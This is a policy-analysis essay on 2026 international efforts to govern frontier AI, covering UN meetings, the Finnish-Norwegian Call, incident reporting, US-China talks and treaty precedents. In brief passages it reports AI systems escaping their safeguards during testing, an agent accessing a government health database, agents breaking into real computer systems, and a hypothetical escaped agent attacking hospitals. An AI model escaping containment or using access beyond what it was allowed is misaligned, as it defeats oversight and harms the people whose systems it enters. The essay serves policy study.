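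*Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that AI companies had usually asked for rules that would not slow them down. But in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details.

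A company that slows AI development alone loses customers to rivals that don't. If rivals agree to hold back products, they may break competition law, and an agreement among American companies would leave out the Chinese ones. Developers probably need several governments to enforce a slowdown, so they have a practical reason to want international rules, whatever they fear from the technology. A slowdown would also suit whichever company was ahead when it began. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, complained to Stokel-Walker that the companies kept urging governments to act together but had not shown up in any meaningful way when the UN discussed AI.

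The executives' motives probably mattered less to politicians than the political cover. A prime minister who wants tests for frontier models can expect to hear that regulation will drive developers away, but that is harder to argue when the developers themselves are asking to slow down. At the UN General Assembly that month, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Mentioning AI doesn't commit a government to act, but the figures suggest that many more leaders felt they had to address it.

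Most of what followed consisted of requests.

| 2026 | Event | What governments decided | What someone asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Nothing binding | Tests before release, shared incident reports, a possible new institution |
| 23 September | UN Security Council briefing | Nothing binding | Common standards, incident reports and narrow bans |
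| 25–26 September | End of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington | A US–China dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | |
| 26 September | Singapore's speech to the General Assembly | Nothing | Consideration of a UN framework convention |
| 28 October | Video meeting of leaders | No agreed rule | A pilot scheme for reporting incidents |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions, both undefined | |
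| 23 November | Bridgetown summit | A call to action | A global framework within a year and more money for poorer countries |

### What the Call asks for

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, led the Call. Press reports differ on how many countries joined. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 plus the European Commission, while AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) gives 22 plus the Commission. The text published on 21 September has 22 signatories, but these include the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and both the president and prime minister of Finland, so they represent 20 countries plus the Commission. The Call remained open to other leaders, so more may have joined before AsiaOne's count in late October,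 or AsiaOne may have counted each signatory as a country.

Some reports also made the Call sound stricter than it is. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes it as a demand for binding international oversight, but the word "binding" does not appear in the Call. The closest word is "mandatory". The leaders ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.

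It is unclear who would make the tests mandatory. A company can drop a rule it imposes on itself, and the leaders did not promise to pass laws at home. The request also does not fit the problem very well. The systems that worried the leaders had got past their safeguards during testing, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have stopped them. Preventing such incidents would take rules on how companies contain a model while they are building and testing it.

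The leaders ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region can get scientific expertise and evaluations they trust.

The leaders' most ambitious request is for UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. A government could meet this request by exploring the idea, however long that took and even if it decided against it.

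Even if governments created the institution, it would have much less power than the WTO. It could write standards and help states check each other, but the leaders do not propose letting it judge states or authorise penalties. When a model crossed a threshold, the institution would call a meeting. That might be valuable in an emergency, since no existing body clearly has this job. But governments would first have to agree on the thresholds, which they have not done since ministers took on the task at Seoul in 2024.

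Stanciuc points out that the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign the Call, so neither country with leading developers has signed it. The signatories still have some power over those developers. The European Commission can restrict the sale of a frontier model in the EU, and the Dutch government can restrict exports of ASML's chipmaking machines. The Call would have had real weight if the leaders had promised to use either power on behalf of a new institution, but they did not.

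### Singapore's pilot for incident reports

Norway and Finland convened the signatories by video on 28 October. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the most concrete suggestion, a pilot scheme for sharing reports of serious AI incidents. Under the scheme, which is still a proposal, interested countries would agree on categories of incident and on what to report about each. They would then look for a secure way to collect and exchange the information, and learn what worked before considering anything larger. Wong also wanted small groups of countries from different regions to lead particular tasks, so that work could start without waiting for everyone.

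Wong took the idea from aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. The comparison is a good one, but aviation gives people a reason to report. US pilots report near misses to NASA instead of the aviation regulator, which generally does not punish unintentional violations reported in time. An AI company that reports a near miss may face bad press, lawsuits and worried customers. Unless the trial AI scheme offered similar protection, companies would probably report only what they expected to become public anyway.

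Most of the information would also have to come from companies in countries that did not sign the Call. Wong acknowledged that what people know about the safety of frontier models comes mainly from their developers. He hoped to add reports from the governments and businesses that use the models, which would reveal some failures but not those inside a developer's laboratory. The Commission might fill part of this gap with the incident reports it receives under the AI Act, if it could share them without disclosing trade secrets.

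Of the requests, incident reporting probably has the best chance of being adopted. It appears in the Call, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that both Altman and Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for it. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Stokel-Walker that governments should handle what they can at home and use the UN for problems that cross borders, and gave incident monitoring as an example. Incident reporting is popular partly because a government can share a report about a dangerous model without having to restrict the model.

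### The Security Council hears the developers

France used its September presidency of the UN Security Council to call a ministerial briefing on frontier AI for 23 September. According to the Center on International Cooperation, this was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes it easier to gain expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons. On the same day, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who had signed the Call, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

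Altman told the Council that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. This condition resembles what companies promised at Seoul and leaves open who decides whether the evidence is strong enough. He also asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, and for secure channels for governments and the operators of critical infrastructure to warn each other of new threats.

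Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already bans these weapons however they are made, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining. A second ban without inspectors would add little. Amodei seems to have recognised this, because he also asked for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models.

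The Security Council is the only UN body that could impose such a rule on every country. In 2004 it required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups, and it could in principle extend this to AI models that help to make them. Either the US or China could veto the resolution. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that at the meeting the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against letting international dialogue "drift toward global governance", while China called for shared governance. Neither position includes an offer to accept inspections.

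### A framework convention at the UN

Three days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested to the General Assembly that states consider a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", among other possibilities. He thought it was too late to ask for a halt, given the rivalry between the great powers and the money at stake. He wanted testing before deployment, clear limits on autonomous systems and ways to intervene when they go wrong. He also thought AI might need its own institution, to do some of what the International Telecommunication Union does for telecommunications and the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common international legal framework, Garekar reports.

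Balakrishnan's idea goes further than the Call because a convention would bind the states that ratified it. But the UN's framework convention on climate change, the model he had in mind, was slow to produce binding limits. Governments adopted it in 1992. The Kyoto Protocol, which added binding limits on emissions for rich countries, did not enter into force until 2005, and the US never ratified it. If an AI convention's first binding limits also came into force thirteen years after its adoption, they would apply to technology very different from what its drafters had known.

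The General Assembly could vote to open negotiations even if the US objected, just as it appointed the scientific panel. Oweke notes that any member state can propose a resolution at any time. But the US and China might not join the resulting convention on frontier AI. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and it entered into force in 2021, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. A convention without the US and China could still help its members agree on standards for the AI they buy, but it would not limit what the leading developers build.

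### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The US and China made the firmest commitments of these months, but only to each other. Their officials discussed AI shortly before Xi's state visit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the end of the visit, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

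The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the AI Dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both. President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence" for the whole technology, so the American name doesn't mean the talks concern only the hypothetical systems that MIRI's draft treaty would prevent.

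If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company's test and began attacking American hospitals, American officials might take this for an attack by the Chinese state. A quick message from Beijing could prevent a dangerous mistake if the company had told its government, the government was willing to admit what had happened, and Washington believed the message. Such messages would be useful even between governments that never agree on any rules.

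The closest precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It didn't limit any weapons, but the two governments agreed a partial ban on nuclear tests the same summer, so a modest channel can accompany a larger agreement. A more recent precedent is less encouraging, because one side wouldn't use the channel. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

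On 17 November, nearly two months after the announcement, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week earlier, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing these methods could matter more than the channel in the long run, because neither government could check the other's models under a future treaty unless both accepted the same tests.

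Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC they had agreed that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Without a definition, neither government can be shown to have broken the agreement. Trump also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

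The agreement on military AI is slightly more definite. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers far more decisions but appears to require less of the human in each, because an officer who quickly approves an AI system's list of targets has taken part in the decision. Neither country could easily check whether the other's officers were exercising real judgement, since that may take only a few minutes longer than approving a list without thought.

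### Bridgetown and the one-year request

Barbados and the UN hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, Xinhua reported. At the end, António Guterres urged member states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not apply these measures on their own, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

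Guterres wanted governments to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That would be very fast for the UN, which took eleven months just to settle the terms of its scientific panel and dialogue on AI. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline. The second dialogue, in May 2027, is an obvious place to start. Guterres did not specify whether the framework should be a treaty, and governments in a hurry would probably choose soft law.

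Many participants cared at least as much about access to AI as about its risks. In the Bridgetown Call to Action, they urged governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries, and proposed pools of chips that countries in a region could share. These concerns overlap with safety. The UN's scientific panel found in a new brief that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in another language, and a company in San Francisco has little reason to test every language.

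Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted safeguards as well as investment. She agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a model in an emergency. She would make this a condition of sale. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and little bargaining power over an AI developer, which could refuse to sell there. A developer would find it harder to refuse the Caribbean states acting together, or the African Union.

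France's president, Emmanuel Macron, suggested using market access on a larger scale. In a video message, he said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and that accepting its principles should be a condition for access to markets. Of all the requests, this is the closest to the WTO's method, because a company that refused would lose valuable market access. But EU institutions make the rules for the European market, so France cannot impose such a condition alone. Other governments could also challenge it under trade law, and a company could meet it easily if the principles were vague.

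Finland tried to connect the different efforts. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* reports that the Finnish communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian Call. Mottley likewise reported that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. By then leaders could sign at least three overlapping texts, none of which imposed a legal duty: the Finnish and Norwegian Call, the Paris Call and the Bridgetown Call to Action.

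### APEC and the G20

Two other forums that include both the US and China dealt with AI at the end of the year. The leaders of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of 21 economies around the Pacific, met in Shenzhen in November. They adopted a general declaration, the Shenzhen Outlook, and a separate *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (Xinhua, 2026). As its title suggests, the statement treats technology mainly as a source of jobs and growth. APEC works by consensus and its declarations do not bind members, so it was never likely to produce enforceable rules.

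The G20's leaders had decided nothing by 5 December because they are not due to meet until mid-December, at Trump's golf club in Doral, Florida. The UK holds the next presidency, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to broker a global agreement on AI, Stanciuc reports. Unlike the signatories of the Call, he would be negotiating with the US, China, India, Japan and France. He would also need all of them to agree, and in 2019 the G20 could only "take note of" the OECD's advice to governments.

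## Explanations for the missing regime, tested against the record

The US holds the G20 presidency in 2026, and a White House official said it would press the other members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*. American opposition is the most visible obstacle to a WTO for AI, but it hardened only in 2025, and governments had not agreed on any binding worldwide rules before then.

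Several other explanations are at least partly true. AI gives governments nothing to exchange that compares with market access, and breaches would be hard to detect. The US and China are rivals, and governments disagree about the danger. The rules would have to bind private companies, and the technology changes faster than diplomats can write treaties. But governments have built regimes in other fields despite most of these obstacles, which allows a rough test of how much each one explains.

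### What Washington and Beijing say they want

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, explained the American position in full at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that governance "must be local" because it should reflect the needs of particular people, and that international efforts are either symbolic or deprive countries of self-determination. He also argued that focusing on "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

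The point about established companies has some merit, since a large developer can afford compliance lawyers and a start-up often can't. The case for local rules is weaker for frontier models, because people in Nairobi can use a model on the day a Californian company releases it.

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution, and that the Department of Justice would watch AI closely, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, he said the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that need careful management, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). However, Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that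 a State Department official would still coordinate with other countries on actual harm.

The administration does not want strict rules at home either. Its executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and it expressly disclaims mandatory licensing, as Tanner and colleagues point out. The administration is therefore unlikely to let an international body license the country's developers.

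China's stated position sounds much more favourable. At the Shanghai AI conference in July, Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, called for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date", an important role for the UN, and continued human control of AI. He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", presumably with American chip controls in mind. The chair's statement from the conference, Xinhua's *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明* (2026), is more detailed, supporting international crisis mechanisms against misuse by terrorists and criminals, mutual recognition of technical standards, and exploring international trade rules for AI.

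The chair's statement proposes no inspectors, tribunal or penalties, and under a "consensus-based" framework China could veto anything it disliked. In trade, by contrast, China defends an organisation with binding rules. In a speech to business leaders in Shenzhen, *Forging Ahead with Resolve Toward a Bright Future for the Asia-Pacific*, Xi (2026) urged them to safeguard the "WTO-centered" trading system and to deepen cooperation on AI.

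China risks little by supporting global governance while the US rejects it. Chatham House, a London foreign policy institute, thinks China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. That is plausible, and the US would probably refuse the same access to its own companies' models. The two governments' public positions therefore differ more than the agreements each would be likely to sign.

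### How delay makes cheating pay

Game theorists use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to work out when rivals can keep an agreement that nobody can enforce from above. Suppose two states have agreed to limit AI development, and in each round each of them either complies or cheats:

- If both comply, each gets 3 (R, for reward).
- If one cheats alone, it gets 5 (T, for temptation), and the other gets 0.
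- If both cheat, each gets 1 (P, for punishment).

In a single round, a state does better by cheating, whatever the other state does. Repetition can change this because the victim can retaliate. Suppose the victim discovers the breach L rounds after it began and cheats from then on. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a state values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. If δ is 0.7, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.1 now.

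A state that always complies gets a total of R/(1 − δ), because it receives 3 in every round. A cheater gets 5 for L rounds and 1 in each round after that, which adds up to [T(1 − δ<sup>L</sup>) + Pδ<sup>L</sup>]/(1 − δ). Comparing the two totals, complying is at least as good when:

δ<sup>L</sup> ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

| Rounds before retaliation (L) | Lowest δ at which complying pays | Lowest δ if the cheater still gets 2 a round after retaliation | Total from cheating at δ = 0.7, where complying gives 10 |
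|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 12.1 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 15.6 |

A state with a discount factor (δ) of 0.7 keeps the agreement if retaliation comes one round after a breach, but breaks it if retaliation takes three. Inspection matters because it shortens this delay (L). If nobody ever detects the breach, no amount of patience is enough to make a state comply.

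Slow enforcement matters less in trade because a government gains fairly little by breaking one rule, and no single breach is likely to decide who dominates the world economy. Brazil waited seven years for permission to retaliate over cotton, yet most WTO members still obey most rulings. If the payoff from cheating alone were 3.5 instead of 5, a state would need a δ of only 0.79 to comply even with a seven-round delay.

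The model also assumes that retaliation takes away the cheater's advantage. This is roughly true of a tariff, which the other side can match, but it may not be true of AI. A country that secretly built a much more capable system might use it to speed up its research, strengthen its armed forces and stay ahead after its rival resumed training. If the cheater still gets 2 a round after retaliation, the required δ rises, as the table shows. If it gets 3 or more, the condition can't hold for any δ below 1. Even a very patient state would then cheat, because it does better than by complying before retaliation and at least as well after it.

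According to Chatham House, the US and China are competing for an advantage that rivals could not match. If each government suspects that the other believes superintelligence would provide one, neither can rely on the threat of retaliation, whether or not the belief is true.

However, the temptation to cheat depends on what a government thinks it would be building. A leader who expected a secret project to produce a system nobody could control might put T below 3. If both sides believed this, neither would want to cheat, and they would mainly need to convince each other of that. The payoffs are invented, so the thresholds are not estimates of how patient real governments must be. But the example shows that slow detection, a lasting lead and disagreement about danger all affect the same calculation, which makes it hard to measure their effects separately.

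### Something to exchange

The lack of a reciprocal bargain explains much of the record. Governments wrote binding rules that affect AI, such as the source-code clauses in trade agreements, when they had commercial concessions to exchange. When they could offer each other only good conduct, they wrote "endeavour" clauses or a treaty that leaves each party to oversee its own compliance.

Trump and Xi discussed trade and AI at the same meetings in 2026. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September the two governments extended their trade truce by two months and kept working on a pledge to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods. By November the planned cuts covered roughly $60 billion, BigGo Finance reported. On AI, the two leaders agreed to talk, to report incidents and to have guardrails, which they did not define. Rivals can evidently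 make precise promises when each wants something from the other and can count what it receives.

But Wu notes that most of the tariff cuts cover non-sensitive goods such as farm products and holiday decorations, and the US tightened its chip controls just before the November meeting. The comparison therefore also fits the explanation that rivalry is the main obstacle, since the two governments made concessions only where little was at stake.

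A more basic problem with the explanation is that governments do have things to offer in exchange for AI rules. The US has advanced chips, the EU has a large market, and both the US and China have models that other countries want. Trager and colleagues designed a regime around market access, and MIRI designed one around chips. No government has taken up either plan, and the lack of a bargain can't explain why nobody has offered one.

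Rivalry between the United States and China may partly explain the missing regime. At New Delhi, Kratsios announced finance from several American agencies and a World Bank fund, along with a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of volunteers, to help other countries adopt American AI. In Shanghai, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. In their speeches, neither man made this help conditional on safety tests. In theory, a poorer country could accept inspections in exchange for access to AI, but it has no reason to make that trade if it can get help from Washington or Beijing without inspections.

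Governments want such help. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN's first dialogue on AI, governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A joint American and Chinese offer of access in return for safety rules would probably attract many countries.

It is harder to see what those countries could offer the US. The UN's scientific panel found that the US has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to Tanner and colleagues. But dominant countries do sometimes agree to bind themselves. The US also dominated world industry in 1947, and it signed the GATT because it wanted export markets and hoped that trade would help its allies recover.

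A bargain may not be enough to keep a powerful country committed, either. The US has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body since 2017, even though the WTO offers the clearest exchange of benefits of any global institution.

### Rivals have agreed before

Rivalry between the US and China cannot be the whole explanation, because agreements reached without China were also limited. China is not a member of the OECD or the G7. The OECD could have adopted a binding Decision in 2019 but chose a Recommendation, and the G7 produced a voluntary code. The Council of Europe also negotiated its treaty without China, and the US was among the countries that worked to weaken the treaty's rules on companies.

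Fear of falling behind China could still have influenced the Americans in each case. Trump gives it as a reason for opposing global rules, Hürriyet Daily News reports, and a government can worry about a rival that isn't taking part in the negotiations. But this worry is hard to separate from a wider dislike of international institutions. The US has also left the World Health Organization and climate agreements, as Chatham House notes, and Trump complained, among other things, that they favoured China.

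Contacts between the United States and China have not closely matched their public statements. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in the same week that Trump rejected global controls at the UN, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. This suggests that Washington objects most strongly to an outside authority and much less to direct talks with Beijing, which it can leave whenever it likes.

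### Companies, hidden breaches and speed

Private companies build most frontier models, and they know far more about them than regulators do. Public bodies struggle to hire the specialists and get the computing power they need to test a model themselves. Chatham House compares the €1 billion allocated to implement and enforce the EU's AI Act with an estimated $527 billion of capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026. That gap is weaker evidence, because regulators never spend as much as the industries they oversee and do not need to.

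Private ownership has not prevented international rules in aviation or chemicals, where governments accept obligations and impose them on companies through national law. Governments have also shown that they can control AI developers when they want to. An American order in June 2026 led Anthropic to shut down two models worldwide, and China stopped the sale of Manus to Meta.

Companies influence what governments want. Chatham House says that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for large models, citing competitiveness. But in September 2026 the heads of several leading developers asked for a coordinated slowdown, and the US still refused to regulate internationally. If corporate opposition were the main obstacle, their appeal should have had more effect, though governments may have doubted that the executives meant it or that the rest of the industry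 agreed.

The difficulty of detecting breaches is a strong objection to a treaty that limits AI training, because inspectors do not yet have all the tools they would need, but it is a weaker objection to milder rules. If governments made a binding promise to report serious AI incidents or publish safety test results, outsiders would notice some failures to comply, yet governments have made no such promise worldwide. Poor detection tends to make a treaty weak, but it doesn't always prevent one. Governments have accepted binding rules that nobody could verify, most notably in the Biological Weapons Convention.

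Treaty drafters already have ways to keep up with fast-changing technology. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 lets its parties tighten the limits on listed ozone-depleting chemicals by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, as long as the vote includes a majority of richer countries and a majority of poorer ones. The new limits then bind every party without new ratification. An AI treaty could adjust its compute thresholds the same way. States would first have to trust each other enough to accept being outvoted, which depends more on politics than on the speed of AI.

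Because AI advances quickly, a country could gain much more from a year of cheating on an AI agreement than from a year of illegal tariffs. This strengthens the concern about slow detection, but AI's speed would matter less if other countries could retaliate quickly.

### Trade, ozone and nuclear weapons

Governments have built three well-known regimes in fields where each country had reasons to cheat. All three took a long time, and each followed a crisis or serious warning.

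| | Trade | Ozone | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What made states join | Access to other members' markets | Limits on trade with outsiders and, after 1990, a fund for poorer countries | Help with civilian nuclear power, pressure and protection from the superpowers, and assurance about neighbours |
| How long it took | 47 years from the GATT's signature to the WTO's compulsory dispute procedure in 1995 | About 15 years from the first scientific warning to the Montreal Protocol's entry into force in 1989 | About 25 years from Hiroshima to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's entry into force in 1970 |
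| Did a crisis come first? | Yes, the tariff wars of the 1930s and the Second World War | Partly, as scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, when talks had already begun | Yes, the bombing of Japan and later the Cuban missile crisis |
| How others can detect a breach | Exporters notice when they lose sales | Instruments measure the chemicals in the air | Inspectors, satellites and intelligence services look for them, with some failures |

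Trade and nuclear diplomacy both began with an ambitious plan that failed. In 1948, 53 countries signed a charter for an International Trade Organization, but President Truman gave up trying to get it through Congress in 1950. The GATT, which governments had intended as a stopgap, survived. In 1946 the US proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work, with no veto over punishments, but the Soviet Union rejected it. In 1968, during the Cold War, the two governments promoted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together because both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries.

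The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is good evidence that rivals can create a binding regime, but it did not limit American or Soviet arsenals. The US and China might similarly agree to keep certain AI capabilities away from everyone else. A rule binding their own developers would be more like the later American and Soviet missile treaties, which depended on decades of experience watching each other's weapons.

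The ozone case is the most encouraging precedent but probably the least comparable to AI. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established what caused the ozone hole, which shows that governments can act on a risk without complete agreement about it. But the American government had estimated that cutting ozone-depleting chemicals would bring the US far more benefits than costs even if no other country followed. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits in 1986 and was looking for substitutes. The US therefore had little to lose by acting first, whereas the Trump administration believes limits on AI would hurt America and help China.

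Violations were also easier to detect than a secret training run, which releases nothing that a laboratory in another country could measure in the air. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of a banned chemical were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply.

Chatham House thinks lasting rules for AI may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing becomes worse for governments than cooperating. The three regimes fit this idea, but they are a biased sample, because a list of successful regimes leaves out the crises that didn't produce one. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement. When they adopted it in May 2025, they left the rules for sharing dangerous pathogens and the resulting vaccines to a later annex.

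AI has had a small test of the same idea. After the incidents in which AI agents broke into real computer systems, leaders signed the Finnish and Norwegian Call, and the US and China agreed on their incident channel. Diplomacy moved faster but produced no binding rules. A much worse incident might produce them, but it might also lead each government to take control of its own developers and trust the other's even less.

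### What studies of other treaties found

The broadest evidence on whether treaties work comes from Steven Hoffman and colleagues' 2022 review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They found 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties, and pooled the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis. A 2016 protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed planned comparisons by subject, type of enforcement, number of member states and study quality.

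Most treaties did not achieve what governments had intended, but those on trade and finance consistently did. Of the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms seemed able to make treaties in other fields more effective. The commentary *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* also casts doubt on the value of health treaties that lack enforcement.

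These findings support the idea that AI needs something like the WTO's exchange of benefits and penalties. They also count against the Council of Europe's treaty, which has no penalty for a breach and belongs to a field where treaties have a poor record. But Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties work mostly by changing what governments regard as normal, and less through slow legal processes. Defenders of the OECD principles and the AI summits hope to achieve something similar.

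The review has several weaknesses as a guide to AI. Countries choose which treaties to join, so a treaty may appear to work because its members already intended to do what it requires. Governments may likewise add penalties only where they are already serious about complying. In that case, adding penalties to an AI treaty that governments did not really want would achieve much less than the review suggests, and they might refuse to join. Trade is also easy to measure, while a security treaty may succeed by preventing something researchers never observe. None of the studies covered an AI treaty, because no such treaty was in force.

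### What the evidence can and cannot separate

The record best supports two explanations. The leading AI powers have not found a deal they value more than their freedom to develop the technology, and the US in particular refuses to accept an outside authority. Private ownership and the speed of change explain less, since other regimes have worked despite both. The difficulty of detecting breaches explains why governments are not ready for a strict limit on training, but not why they have avoided binding duties that would be easier to check.

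It is much harder to say whether rivalry causes the lack of a bargain or just makes it worse. The US could offer China chips in return for inspections, but it uses its control over chips to slow China down. An observer could accurately describe this decision as rivalry or as the lack of a bargain.

Disagreement about risk has a similar problem as an explanation. The US and China both signed the Bletchley text on catastrophic risk in 2023, so they could agree on the danger in words, though the American government has since changed. A government that expects to win the race has an obvious reason to call the risks speculative, and one that fears losing has a reason to emphasise them. It is unclear from their public statements whether their beliefs shape their policies or the other way round.

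Historical comparison can't settle which explanation is right, because there is only one AI race and governments have been trying to manage it for less than a decade. The next few years may provide better evidence. If an American government offered chips in return for inspections and China accepted, the lack of a bargain would look like the main reason no regime exists, but if China refused a generous offer, secrecy and rivalry would look more important. Neither government has made such an offer.
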